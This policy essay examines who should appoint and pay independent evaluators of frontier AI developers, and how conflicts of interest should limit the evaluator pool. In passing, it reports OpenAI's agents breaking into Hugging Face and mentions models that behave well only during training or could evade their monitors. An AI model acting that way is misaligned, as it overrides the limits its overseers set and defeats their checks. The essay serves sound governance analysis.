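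SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, as the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows, although AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that it failed that year. The essay describes an early version, in which the state attorney general would have accredited private bodies, and developers that met those bodies' standards would have gained protection in lawsuits. Legislators dropped both features. In late August they also dropped a planned standards commission and made it explicit that hiring an independent verification organization (IVO) was voluntary, according to the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group that opposed the bill. Under the law, a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive.

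The FRONTIER Act is further from becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was introduced on 23 July and referred to committee. If it passed, it could displace the Illinois audit, but the developer would still choose its evaluator. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among the targets of the Act's ban on new state obligations.

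One clause of the bill might change that. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could at any time require a very large developer "to obtain an ad hoc assessment", or require "a licensed IVO to prepare and submit an assessment report". The official could do this to check earlier findings or after a serious incident. The second power might cover an IVO the developer had never hired, but the clause doesn't say who would choose that IVO. A developer could argue that the power covers only the IVO already under contract.

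Other measures don't change who chooses the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues list an Ohio bill under which the attorney general would license independent verification organizations (IVOs) on a voluntary basis, and a Virginia law that only orders a study of the idea.

### The developer or its board

Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the Illinois law, according to *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026). Anthropic has also published a framework for federal regulation, which is quoted at length in *SB 813* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). Under Anthropic's framework, developers would "regularly engage at least one qualified independent evaluator". The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and have wide freedom to publish, but the developer would still choose the evaluator.

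A developer knows which skills are needed to evaluate its newest model, and it can appoint an evaluator quickly. OpenAI had METR's team on its premises within weeks of the July break-in, before its own inquiry had finished. A developer may also share more with an evaluator it trusts. Bond-rating agencies, for example, seem to have become more accurate when issuers paid them, possibly because the issuers shared private information.

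A developer that can choose its evaluator can also replace it. Illinois forbids developers to "condition any payment or the amount of any payment" on an audit's results. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but it doesn't stop the developer from hiring a different auditor next year. An auditor that reports bad news can therefore lose as much future work as it could without the rule. Illinois also requires the developer to publish each report with only limited redactions, so outsiders should notice a change of auditor. They would learn more if the developer had to explain the change. Companies listed on American stock exchanges already have to report a change of financial auditor and any recent disagreements with the former one.

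Managers of listed companies in the United States also don't choose the financial auditor. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a committee of independent directors has appointed the auditor. A frontier developer could similarly let a safety committee appoint its evaluator. The OpenAI Foundation has such a committee, which will receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

This would help most when managers want to hide bad news from directors. It would help less if directors were as eager as managers to release the model, or relied on managers to tell them what needed testing. Directors can also have ties to evaluators. Paul Christiano, for example, would have to stay out of any OpenAI Foundation board decision about hiring METR because he is married to one of METR's investigators.

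### A market of licensed evaluators

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and the policy writer Dean Ball have argued for a market in private oversight. The government would decide how safe AI must be and license private organisations, which would compete to check developers against that standard. Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, turned Ball's version into model legislation. According to AI Frontiers, supporters argue that agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. Competing evaluators could keep improving their methods.

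A licence also gives the evaluator something to lose besides its client. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risks. An IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Illinois has no comparable penalty.

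A simple calculation shows how well this threat might work. Suppose an IVO has *n* clients, each worth the same future fees, *F*. Reporting a serious problem costs it one client. Hiding the problem puts its licence, and therefore all its clients, at risk. If *p* is the chance that the regulator discovers the deception and revokes the licence, honesty pays only if

*p* × *n* × *F* > *F*, or *p* > 1/*n*

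An IVO with 100 clients would have a financial reason to be honest if the chance of discovery were above 1%. With four clients, the chance would have to be above 25%. Very few companies are big enough to need a licensed IVO under the bill, so an IVO would have few clients. Like the earlier calculation about future fees, this one leaves out professional ethics and reputation.

The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, perhaps few organisations would accept the work, since a single disaster could bankrupt them. But the protection would remove one of the larger penalties for careless work.

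The government would need expertise to license evaluators too. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that "every element of the applicant's plan is adequate", including its tests and methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. An agency that can judge an IVO's methods could probably also judge which IVO suits a particular developer. The bill would have expert panels advise on licences, and they could advise on appointments too.

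The Business Software Alliance makes a related complaint about California's SB 813, which sets no minimum experience or track record for an IVO. The group fears that the state's designation will lend credibility to weak evaluators. Its members include OpenAI and Microsoft, which have an interest in avoiding assessment, but it is right about the gap, which California's agency has until 2028 to fill.

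The list of licensed evaluators may also be very short. The Malackowskis write that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist", and the market for IVOs will draw on the same few people. A short list would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient evaluator. Chile's emissions tests, for example, became stricter when drivers had only one inspector. But if there were only two licensed IVOs, revoking one licence could leave some developers with nobody to assess them. The regulator would therefore hesitate to revoke a licence, and the IVOs would know that.

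These arguments support using private evaluators and keeping their methods current, but they don't show that developers should choose their own evaluators. A government could license the same organisations, let them compete on quality, and have someone other than the developers decide which one assesses which developer.

### A government agency or its own testers

A government could name a private evaluator for each developer or have its own staff do the evaluation. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test frontier models, though developers cooperate with them voluntarily.

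Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants AI regulation modelled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block a model that fails testing. His proposal calls for "a qualified third party", rather than the government, to do the testing. The FAA has long delegated much of its certification work to employees of the aircraft manufacturers. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators concluded that the agency had delegated too much to Boeing. An agency with legal authority but too few experts can end up letting the company choose its own evaluators.

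Governments do have powers that private evaluators lack. They can compel a developer to open its systems. Their staff are not paid by developers and can use classified knowledge of nuclear and biological weapons to judge whether a model's answers are dangerous. The experiments on expert witnesses also offer some support, because the John Jay team found that court-appointed experts were less biased than those hired by one side.

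Political pressure is a serious objection to having the government appoint evaluators. Ministers may want their country's developers to beat foreign rivals, or may want to punish a company that has criticised them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary who licenses IVOs, and the Commerce Department also exists to promote American business. Government priorities can also change quickly. In 2025 both the British and the American institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names, and the American one put more emphasis on innovation.

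Governments also use AI. Both the Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, so an evaluator working to those definitions could overlook dangers in the government's own use of a model.

Developers also pressure evaluators, usually in private. A public agency answers to legislators and courts, which makes some kinds of interference easier to expose. The FRONTIER Act would weaken this advantage by exempting assessment reports from freedom of information requests, although developers would have to publish redacted versions. Interference would be harder if the officials who appoint evaluators had fixed terms and published their reasons for each choice.

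Hiring experts is a more practical problem, because government pay is far below what frontier developers offer and ordinary civil service recruitment takes months. Britain's institute hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind within about a year of its launch, so a government can recruit quickly if it treats the work as a priority. An agency that only appoints evaluators would also need far fewer specialists than one that did all the testing.

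Even a capable agency might not pay attention to an evaluator's findings. Gujarat's regulator had the power to close factories, but it gave the auditors' reports only a cursory look. A government would gain little from appointing an evaluator if it then ignored the findings.

### Skilled-person reviews in British finance

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks and other financial firms, can order an outside expert to review a firm that worries it. The law calls this expert a skilled person. Either the firm or the FCA can make the appointment, and a review works roughly as follows:

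1. The FCA decides what it wants examined, such as a bank's controls against money laundering.
2. It either tells the firm to appoint a reviewer or appoints one itself. If the firm appoints, the FCA must nominate or approve the reviewer.
3. The firm pays in both cases.
4. The firm and its contractors must give the reviewer any help that the reviewer reasonably needs.
5. The FCA receives the report and decides what to do about it.

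If an AI regulator had held these powers in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI could have proposed METR and the regulator could have approved the choice within days. The regulator would have set the scope, so OpenAI could not have decided alone to end the period under review on 13 July or to leave out how it handled its own inquiry. If OpenAI had proposed an unsuitable evaluator, the regulator could have appointed a better one.

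This arrangement shows that a company can pay for a review without controlling who does it. It also lets the regulator focus on difficult cases and leave routine choices to the firm, subject to approval. The FRONTIER Act's clause on ad hoc assessments could work similarly if it explicitly allowed the Under Secretary to choose the IVO.

The British system has weaknesses that could be worse in AI. Accounting and consulting firms do many of the reviews and sell other services to the same industry, so even a reviewer appointed by the FCA may hope for later work from the company it reviews. The FCA's long experience of supervising these companies helps it set a sensible scope for reviews, but a new AI regulator would have to build that knowledge while already appointing reviewers.

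Researchers could compare the findings of reviewers appointed by firms with those of reviewers appointed by the FCA. They would have to account for the possibility that the FCA appoints reviewers itself in the more serious cases, where any reviewer would probably find more problems.

### An independent administrator

An independent administrator that neither builds models nor sells evaluations would match evaluators with developers. The economists in Gujarat did this job for two years, and false reports of compliance fell sharply, although back-checks probably contributed too.

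Kalkar and colleagues propose a limited version for AI, based on the FCA's reviews. The administrator of a common fund would select one or more IVOs to review disputed findings or carry out extra assessments. They also worry that evaluators who depend on frontier developers will mostly answer the developers' questions. Employers and public services that use AI need to know how a system affects their own work and customers, so an administrator could commission evaluations for them as well.

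An administrator would not sell models or run for election, but someone would still have to choose its leaders. Few people understand frontier evaluation, and many of them know each other. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of frontier companies. An administrator that recruited from this circle could favour one view of AI risk even if no company paid it. But people recruited from outside might struggle to recognise a good evaluator.

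California's abandoned standards commission shows how hard it is to balance such a body. The June version of SB 813 gave it seven members: two from businesses that develop or use AI, one academic, one representative each for civil society and workers, the head of the state accountancy board, and the attorney general. Industry could not have outvoted the others, but the governor would have appointed five of the seven, leaving much of the political influence that an independent body is meant to avoid. Staggered terms and several appointing authorities could reduce that influence.

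An administrator also needs legal backing. Plants in Gujarat's new system had to accept the auditor assigned to them. If an AI administrator relied on voluntary cooperation, a developer could refuse to give the appointed evaluator access.

### A liability insurer

AI Frontiers objects to licensed markets because developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. It proposes that governments instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer has a financial reason to find out how likely a disaster is because it might have to pay for the damage, whereas the penalty for a lenient IVO might be losing its licence. The insurer could assess the developer itself or appoint an evaluator, then charge more for a dangerous model or refuse to cover it.

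This works only if the insurer can estimate the risk. Suppose a policy covers up to $10 billion of damage, and any disaster would use up the whole amount. The premium, before the insurer's costs and profit, should be

premium = yearly chance of disaster × amount covered

The premium should be $10 million if the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.1%, and $100 million if it is 1%. An insurer would need a very long time to learn from experience which figure was right. If it initially thought the two equally likely, ten years without a disaster should make it only about 52% confident in the lower one. Ten years without a disaster at five similar developers would raise that to about 61%.

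Insurers do cover other rare disasters, relying on models and engineering inspections where past losses are a poor guide. They could also learn from smaller accidents, since claims for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face would show which developers had poor controls. But poor controls against hacking may be weak evidence of the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

The limit on the policy also gives the insurer less reason than society has to prevent a disaster. Suppose the disaster would really cause $500 billion of damage, and better safeguards would cut its yearly chance from 1% to 0.5%. The insurer would save an average of $50 million a year and society $2.5 billion. The insurer's savings would justify paying for a thorough evaluation, but not insisting on a long delay to a valuable release, even if the delay were worth it to everyone else. American nuclear power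 has a similar problem. Private insurers cover the first part of the damage from an accident, reactor owners share the next part, and federal law limits their total liability.

Insurers could also compete on leniency. If the developer chooses its insurer, the insurer with the most optimistic evaluator can offer the lowest premium and win the business. This could happen even if every insurer were honest, because the lowest of several honest estimates will often be too low. An insurer could then collect premiums for decades before a disaster exposed its mistake, and the managers who set the price might have retired by then.

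The prospect of paying claims should still make insurers more careful than evaluators who have no money at stake. Regulators could strengthen that incentive by requiring insurers to hold enough capital to pay a large claim. But capital rules can also reward insurers for understating risk, as they did when American life insurers turned to inflated private ratings. An AI insurer could likewise benefit from a flattering report if the capital it had to hold depended on its evaluator's findings. The regulator would then need its own estimate of the risk, or an evaluator that the insurer had not chosen.

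### The candidates compared

The entries below are judgements rather than measurements. "Independence" means independence from the developer, and "speed" means how soon the body could appoint an evaluator.

| Appointing body | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Accountability | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's managers | Low | High | Days | To the board and owners | Picking or keeping a lenient evaluator |
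| Developer's board | Low to moderate | Moderate; relies on managers for information | Days to weeks | To shareholders, or to a nonprofit's mission | Directors want the same release as managers |
| Developer, from a licensed list | Low to moderate | High, if the licensor can judge evaluators' methods | Days once the list exists; perhaps years to create it | The evaluator also answers to the licensor | Shopping for the most lenient licensed evaluator |
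| Government agency naming a private evaluator | High | Uneven | Days to weeks, if it has expert staff | To legislators and courts | Political pressure or inattention |
| Government's own testers | High | Strong on classified subjects; limited by pay elsewhere | Slow to recruit; fast once in place | To legislators and courts | Too few skilled staff, or political pressure |
| Independent administrator | Potentially high | High, if it recruits from the field | Weeks; slow to set up | Weak unless a law defines its duties | Capture by its funders or a narrow circle of experts |
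| Liability insurer | Moderate; the developer is its customer | Good on common losses, poor on rare catastrophes | Weeks | To its owners and insurance regulators | Underestimating rare disasters to win customers |

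## Deciding who may be in the evaluator pool

An appointing body can choose well only if the evaluator pool, the set of qualified evaluators, contains good candidates. Loose entry rules let people with a financial stake in a developer judge its models, but strict rules could exclude almost everyone who understands the models, because many of those people have worked for a developer and still own shares in it.

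The three usual remedies for a conflict of interest are disclosure, where the evaluator does the work and readers learn about the conflict; recusal, where a person or organisation stays out of a particular assessment; and exclusion, where they stay out of the pool altogether. Disclosure removes nobody from the pool, but readers have to guess how much the conflict mattered. The evaluator may not know either, since the experts Murrie studied thought allegiance affected other people but not themselves.

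The choice of remedy greatly affects the size of the pool. Suppose 100 people can do the work, and 60 of them have a serious tie to one of four developers, 15 to each. Excluding all 60 leaves 40. Recusing each of them only from assessing the developer they have a tie to leaves 85 for every assessment. But a tie to one developer can also sway someone's judgement of its rivals, and disqualifying people for that too would again leave only 40.

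### Three sets of rules

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of twelve organisations that Transluce founded and chairs. In December 2025 it published AEF-1, a standard titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Evaluators that follow AEF-1 must publish a conflict-of-interest policy, and they fill in a checklist for each evaluation.

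The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei and Altman promised to embed evaluators. The letter had more than 100 signatories when it came out, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and now has more than 200. It mostly concerns organisations. Its only condition for individuals is that evaluators "disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest".

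*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard for the lead auditor, who takes responsibility for the whole assessment, than for the specialists who help.

| Conflict | AEF-1 | September letter | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the assessed developer | Disclose | Disclose and mitigate | No direct holdings for lead auditors; others disclose |
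| Fees | Must not depend on findings; disclose financial dependence | Must not depend on findings | Must not depend on findings; no material dependence on one client |
| Consulting for the developer | Disclose | No "other significant commercial business" | Strict boundary between assessing and consulting |
| Former jobs | Checklist asks only about current ones | No specific rule | Cooling-off period, or a narrow role as a subcontractor |
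| Ties to a rival developer | Disclose a rival's stake in the evaluator | No frontier developer may own or govern the evaluator | Ban on lead auditors' shares covers only the assessed company |

The agreement between these texts is weaker support than it looks, because much the same people wrote them. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce are among Brundage's co-authors, and several co-authors signed the letter. They know which rules are workable for evaluators, but they would also be subject to those rules.

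### Shares, fees and consulting

Evaluators who own shares in a developer are usually recused from assessing it, because they would lose money if a bad report delayed a release. How much they would lose depends on the size and type of the holding. If a report lowers a developer's value by 2%, someone with $500,000 of its shares loses $10,000, while someone with $200,000 in an index fund that has 5% of its money in the developer loses $200. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* accordingly excludes diversified funds from its definition of direct equity.

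Brundage and colleagues apply the ban only to lead auditors because so many frontier AI experts own shares that excluding them all could leave the pool too small. Former employees of private companies also find it hard to sell their shares at short notice. A lead auditor without shares could still put their name to the work of a specialist who has plenty. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest making lead auditors sign their findings. A stricter rule would extend the ban to anyone who helps write the conclusions. Anthropic goes further still on paper, saying in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold any equity in the company they are evaluating.

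Shares in a rival give an evaluator a reason to be harsh. AEF-1's control clause covers only control by "the system provider", so, as Bak-Coleman points out, OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaking it. His real example is a milder case, in which Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025 and OpenAI later chose Goodfire as one of its assessors. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists have a useful rule for such cases, which treats a tie to the maker of a competing product as a conflict when experts write treatment guidelines. An expert with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects.

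The usual remedy for financial dependence is to limit the share of an evaluator's income that comes from any one client. Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their yearly fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that these figures would suit AI, which has so few clients. An evaluator with four equally large developers as clients would need at least 60% of its income from elsewhere to stay within a 10% limit, or 40% to stay within a 15% limit. Such limits would favour big consulting firms, which have many other clients, over the specialists who know most about frontier models.

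If an evaluator has consulted for a developer, the whole organisation should recuse itself, because an evaluator that helped fix a developer's safeguards would later be assessing its own work. The September letter's ban on other significant business could apply to Apollo, which is also OpenAI's research partner, and Accenture, which sells consulting on a much larger scale, depending on what counts as significant.

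The ban shouldn't cover every past project, though. Bak-Coleman objects to a researcher having consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion before co-writing a Transluce report on how models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, behave in conversations about mental health. Readers should know about the consulting, but it concerned a different risk, so the case for recusal is weaker than if the report had been about persuasion.

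### Jobs, family and friends

AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred within the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman found an example of this gap. An evaluator who co-wrote METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. He links to METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have volunteered the fact although the checklist didn't require it. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers had to take a lot on trust. This makes the evaluator's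 job negotiation matter more than it would in a report that anyone could check.

An evaluator who is discussing a job with a developer should be recused immediately from assessing that developer. The evaluator can choose between the talks and the assessment, and the pool loses one member for a few weeks. Past employment is harder to handle, because a ban on former employees would exclude many of the people who know how the developer's systems work. A former employee may feel loyal to old colleagues, or may have left angry and be too harsh. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which the person is recused. Where a long period would exclude too many people, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work as subcontractors "with a very specific technical remit".

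Recusal is again the usual remedy for conflicts involving close family. Transluce applies it to anyone with a significant financial interest in the developer, including through a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependent. That would miss an evaluator whose sister owns a fortune in the developer's shares, a case Bak-Coleman invented to show the gaps in AEF-1. A rule could add siblings and parents without shrinking the pool much, and it could cover a relative's position as well as their money. METR's investigator who is married to an OpenAI Foundation director would then stay out of future assessments of OpenAI, though METR could still do them.

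Evaluators usually only have to disclose friendships with developers' staff, because nobody can define friendship precisely and the field is so small. METR wrote in one report that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises METR's candour but argues that accountants' rules would probably disqualify it. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone they were auditing would normally count as conflicted. A pool could adopt that rule without policing every friendship. It could also ask evaluators to rent their own offices.

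### Donors and free computing

Evaluators that take donations should usually have to disclose them, and should be excluded if a donor gets a say in the findings. Transluce refuses money "that would grant a funder editorial control over its outputs", but unlike METR, it accepts gifts from developers' employees. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees.

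Transluce's 32% is well above the usual limit for a single client's fees. Anthropic itself can't withdraw the money, so the donations give it less influence than a contract would. But donors whose wealth is in Anthropic shares have the same interest in the company's value, and an evaluator may hesitate to upset them. Transluce's figures also count only people who worked for a developer when they gave, so they would omit a founder who had left with a billion dollars in shares. A better disclosure rule would cover any large donor with a major stake in a developer, whether or not the donor ever worked there.

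Public bodies can have this problem too. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports links between a United Nations panel on AI and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

Few evaluators could afford to test frontier models without free access and computing credits, so the usual remedy for these is also disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied free tokens for METR's autumn assessment of it, and that METR mostly used them to analyse data. Credits that an evaluator can use only on the assessment are borrowed equipment, like a ladder that a factory lends an inspector. If they also pay for the evaluator's other research, they are closer to income, and the rules should count them as such. Transluce's policy allows it to accept both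 kinds if it discloses them.

### The dispute over effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members think AI could cause a global catastrophe, and its donors have funded much of the research on that risk. As Curi reported in September, critics have singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to the movement and to AI companies.

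Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced who funded the Forum's twelve members and where their people had worked. "Billionaires invest in AI companies, and they fund charities," he writes, and the charities then set up the evaluators. The head of Guidelight, one of the groups he examines, had worked for OpenAI, a Georgetown University centre with effective altruist funding and an effective altruist philanthropy. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had the same links to them. Gyges says that METR "is not meaningfully independent".

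Evaluators answer doubts about their independence mainly by pointing to their rules. SecureBio writes, "We do not allow any AI developers to exercise organizational or financial control." It does ask some companies to cover its costs, and it discloses when they do. METR refuses developers' money. It also has an internal policy under which staff are asked to imagine publishing every detail of a conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider would "have materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman thinks METR and its peers fail this test. The test is good, but METR's staff apply it to themselves, and they are poor judges of how they look to outsiders. An appointing body could apply it instead.

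The critics describe several problems that would bias an evaluator in different directions. Friends at Anthropic, or donors who own its shares, would tend to make an evaluator lenient towards it. A belief that AI may kill everyone would tend to make the evaluator harsh, or at least more interested in catastrophes than in everyday harms. The rules for donors, jobs and family can deal with much of the bias from personal and financial ties, and applying them doesn't require asking what anyone believes.

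Excluding people for their beliefs would be a mistake. Everyone qualified to evaluate frontier models has some view about how dangerous they are, so excluding people who are worried would leave only those who aren't. Bak-Coleman has a view too, since he calls the idea that AI is poised to destroy humanity a "crank" claim. Beliefs still matter, though. Among the forensic psychologists Neal studied, views on the death penalty differed according to which side they would work for.

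A judge may have general opinions about crime but shouldn't hear a case after announcing that the defendant is guilty. A similar rule would work for evaluators. Someone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous could assess any developer, but someone who had publicly declared a particular model safe or unsafe before examining it would stay out of that model's assessment. The rule would apply equally to people who campaign for a pause and people who campaign against regulation.

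The appointing body could deal with the remaining differences by choosing evaluators with a mix of views. The September letter asks developers to embed several organisations with differing viewpoints and to let them publish where their conclusions differ. Under such a rule, the appointing body would check that the organisations don't all depend on the same few donors, since three evaluators from one network may share a single viewpoint. It could also test whether beliefs affect findings by giving the same transcripts to people with opposing views and comparing their ratings. If the ratings hardly differed, the dispute would matter much less.

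### Competence and routes in

An evaluator with no conflicts of interest but little skill is also dangerous, because it can miss problems and honestly report that it found none. Anthropic lists expertise before independence in its criteria. That expertise includes knowing how tests can mislead, such as when a model behaves well only because it is in training.

No single kind of expertise covers every risk. Someone who can judge whether a model would help make a virus may know little about whether the model hides its intentions. Admitting organisations to the pool for particular fields therefore makes sense. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with graded certificates and endorsements for specialities. A lead auditor would bring in specialists as subcontractors and remain responsible for the whole audit.

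Experience is a convenient proof of skill, but requiring it would keep out every new organisation, and developers control who gets it. A practical examination would be fairer. The appointing body could plant ten flaws in a test system and admit teams that find at least eight. A team with a 90% chance of finding each flaw would pass about 93% of the time, and a team with a 50% chance would pass about 5% of the time. The examiners would need to keep changing the flaws, and planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

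Whether evaluators need security clearance should also depend on the field. Those who compare a model's answers with classified knowledge of nuclear weapons need it. Requiring it for every assessment would exclude many foreign experts and delay newcomers for months. Evaluators who don't need access to state secrets still have to show that they can protect a developer's secrets.

New organisations could start as subcontractors under an experienced lead, or be admitted provisionally to one field. Governments could also do some of the work themselves while private capacity grows. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that US Representative Sara Jacobs is preparing a bill along these lines.

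### How many people can do the work

The best public figures count organisations and teams rather than qualified individuals. The Forum has twelve members, but not all of them test frontier models. OpenAI has named four assessors. Anthropic works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and in October was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Not counting those in talks, the two companies have six organisations between them, since METR works for both. The teams are also small. Irwin reports that six METR staff were due to get employee-like access. "The AI universe is a very small one," Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told her.

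Demand for evaluators could grow quickly. Massachusetts legislators are negotiating a bill that would require a yearly compliance audit of each developer and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months. If the bill covered five developers, evaluators would have to complete about 20 assessments a year.

METR's autumn work at Anthropic gives a rough idea of the labour involved. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. At that rate, a dozen people could do all 20 assessments. But METR was studying only how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. If each risk evaluation covered four subjects of that size, the work would need about 40 people. If conflict rules disqualified half of the field, the field would need about 80 people, and more to give the appointing body a real choice.

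This crude estimate suggests a shortage of dozens of experienced people rather than thousands. A shortage of that size is serious this year but could be much smaller in three years, so it justifies temporary exceptions better than permanently weak rules.

### An expert with two ties

A hypothetical expert once advised developer A and received shares that have now vested, meaning they are hers to keep. She can't easily sell them because A is a private company. Six months ago she left a job at developer B, in which she owns no shares. She now works for an evaluator and has no tie to developer C.

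| Her role | AEF-1 | September letter | Transluce's policy | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead the assessment of A | Yes, with disclosure | Yes, if her employer discloses and mitigates the conflict | No, if her shares are significant | No |
| Specialist on A | Yes, with disclosure | As above | No, if her shares are significant | Yes, with disclosure |
| Lead the assessment of B | Yes, with disclosure of her shares in A | As above | Yes, perhaps with extra oversight | Not until a cooling-off period ends |
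| Specialist on B | Yes, with disclosure of her shares in A | As above | Yes, perhaps with extra oversight | Yes, as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task |
| Lead the assessment of C | Yes, with disclosure of her shares in A | As above | Yes, perhaps with extra oversight | Yes |

AEF-1 and the letter leave the most discretion to her employer, so two employers could follow both and still treat her quite differently. None of the texts would automatically stop her from leading the assessment of C, even though her shares in A might gain value if C had to delay a model. The heart specialists' rule would handle this better, because she could run tests on C's models and argue about what the results mean, while colleagues without shares in a rival wrote the conclusions.

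She should take no part in assessing A, since other people can do it. Her knowledge of B is harder to replace. She could show the team where B keeps its monitoring records, or run a hacking test that a colleague could repeat, without judging whether B's safeguards are good enough. If she were one of only two or three people able to run an essential test on A, the appointing body could make an exception, provided it published its reasons and had someone else check her results.

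## Assigning evaluators to developers and paying them

Once a pool exists, someone has to match its evaluators with developers and pay for their work. The largest American developers will soon do both themselves. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies behind the White House Accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She is right about these omissions, though she runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from standards it already meets.

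### One assignment from start to finish

Suppose instead that an independent administrator assigns the evaluator. A developer plans to give its AI agents wider permissions inside the company, and the administrator wants to know whether the agents could evade the system that monitors them.

The administrator starts by writing down which models and monitoring tools the evaluation covers, what question the evaluator must answer, what evidence that will take and roughly how much work is involved. It should do this before considering any candidates, because otherwise someone could write the task around a favoured evaluator. Before that, Kalkar and colleagues would ask whether this use of AI needs evaluating at all and whether an outside organisation needs to do it.

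Next, the administrator removes from the pool every evaluator that lacks the skills or security for this task, then every one with a disqualifying conflict of interest. It chooses among the rest and tells the developer the result.

The developer then has a short time, perhaps a week, to object. Kalkar and colleagues would accept only a documented conflict or a gap in the evaluator's qualifications as grounds, and someone other than the developer has to rule on the objection. If the developer could reject evaluators without giving a reason, it would regain much of its power to choose its own. Suppose five evaluators qualify and the developer thinks one of them is lenient. A random draw would select that one 20% of the time. If the developer can reject three names, the chance rises to 80%.

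A developer could also deliberately create a conflict of interest. Some companies consult several law firms before a dispute so that none of those firms can act for the other side. A developer could similarly offer a strict evaluator a small consulting contract and later object that the two are business partners. Evaluators could agree to refuse such work as a condition of joining the pool. The administrator could also publish every objection and its outcome, so that others could see if a developer kept objecting to the same evaluators.

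If no objection succeeds, the evaluator signs a contract with the administrator that fixes the scope, deadline and fee. The developer and the evaluator sign a separate agreement on access and confidentiality. Its terms should be standard, because a developer that negotiates each agreement can give better access to the evaluators it likes. The administrator pays the evaluator in stages from money it collected from the developer before the work began.

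### Lotteries, turns and bids

The administrator could choose among the qualified evaluators by lottery, fixed rotation, or competitive bidding.

| | Lottery | Fixed order | Competitive bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | None in the draw itself; possible in the filters before it | As for a lottery, if the order was random to begin with | Depends on the panel that judges the bids |
| Expertise | Good enough, but not necessarily the best match | As for a lottery | Best match, if the panel can judge the plans |
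| Cost | Low | Lowest | High; every bidder writes a plan and most of them lose |
| Ways to manipulate it | Repeating the draw, or controlling who enters it | Timing a request to suit a favoured evaluator's turn | Lobbying the panel, underbidding, or writing the task to suit one bidder |

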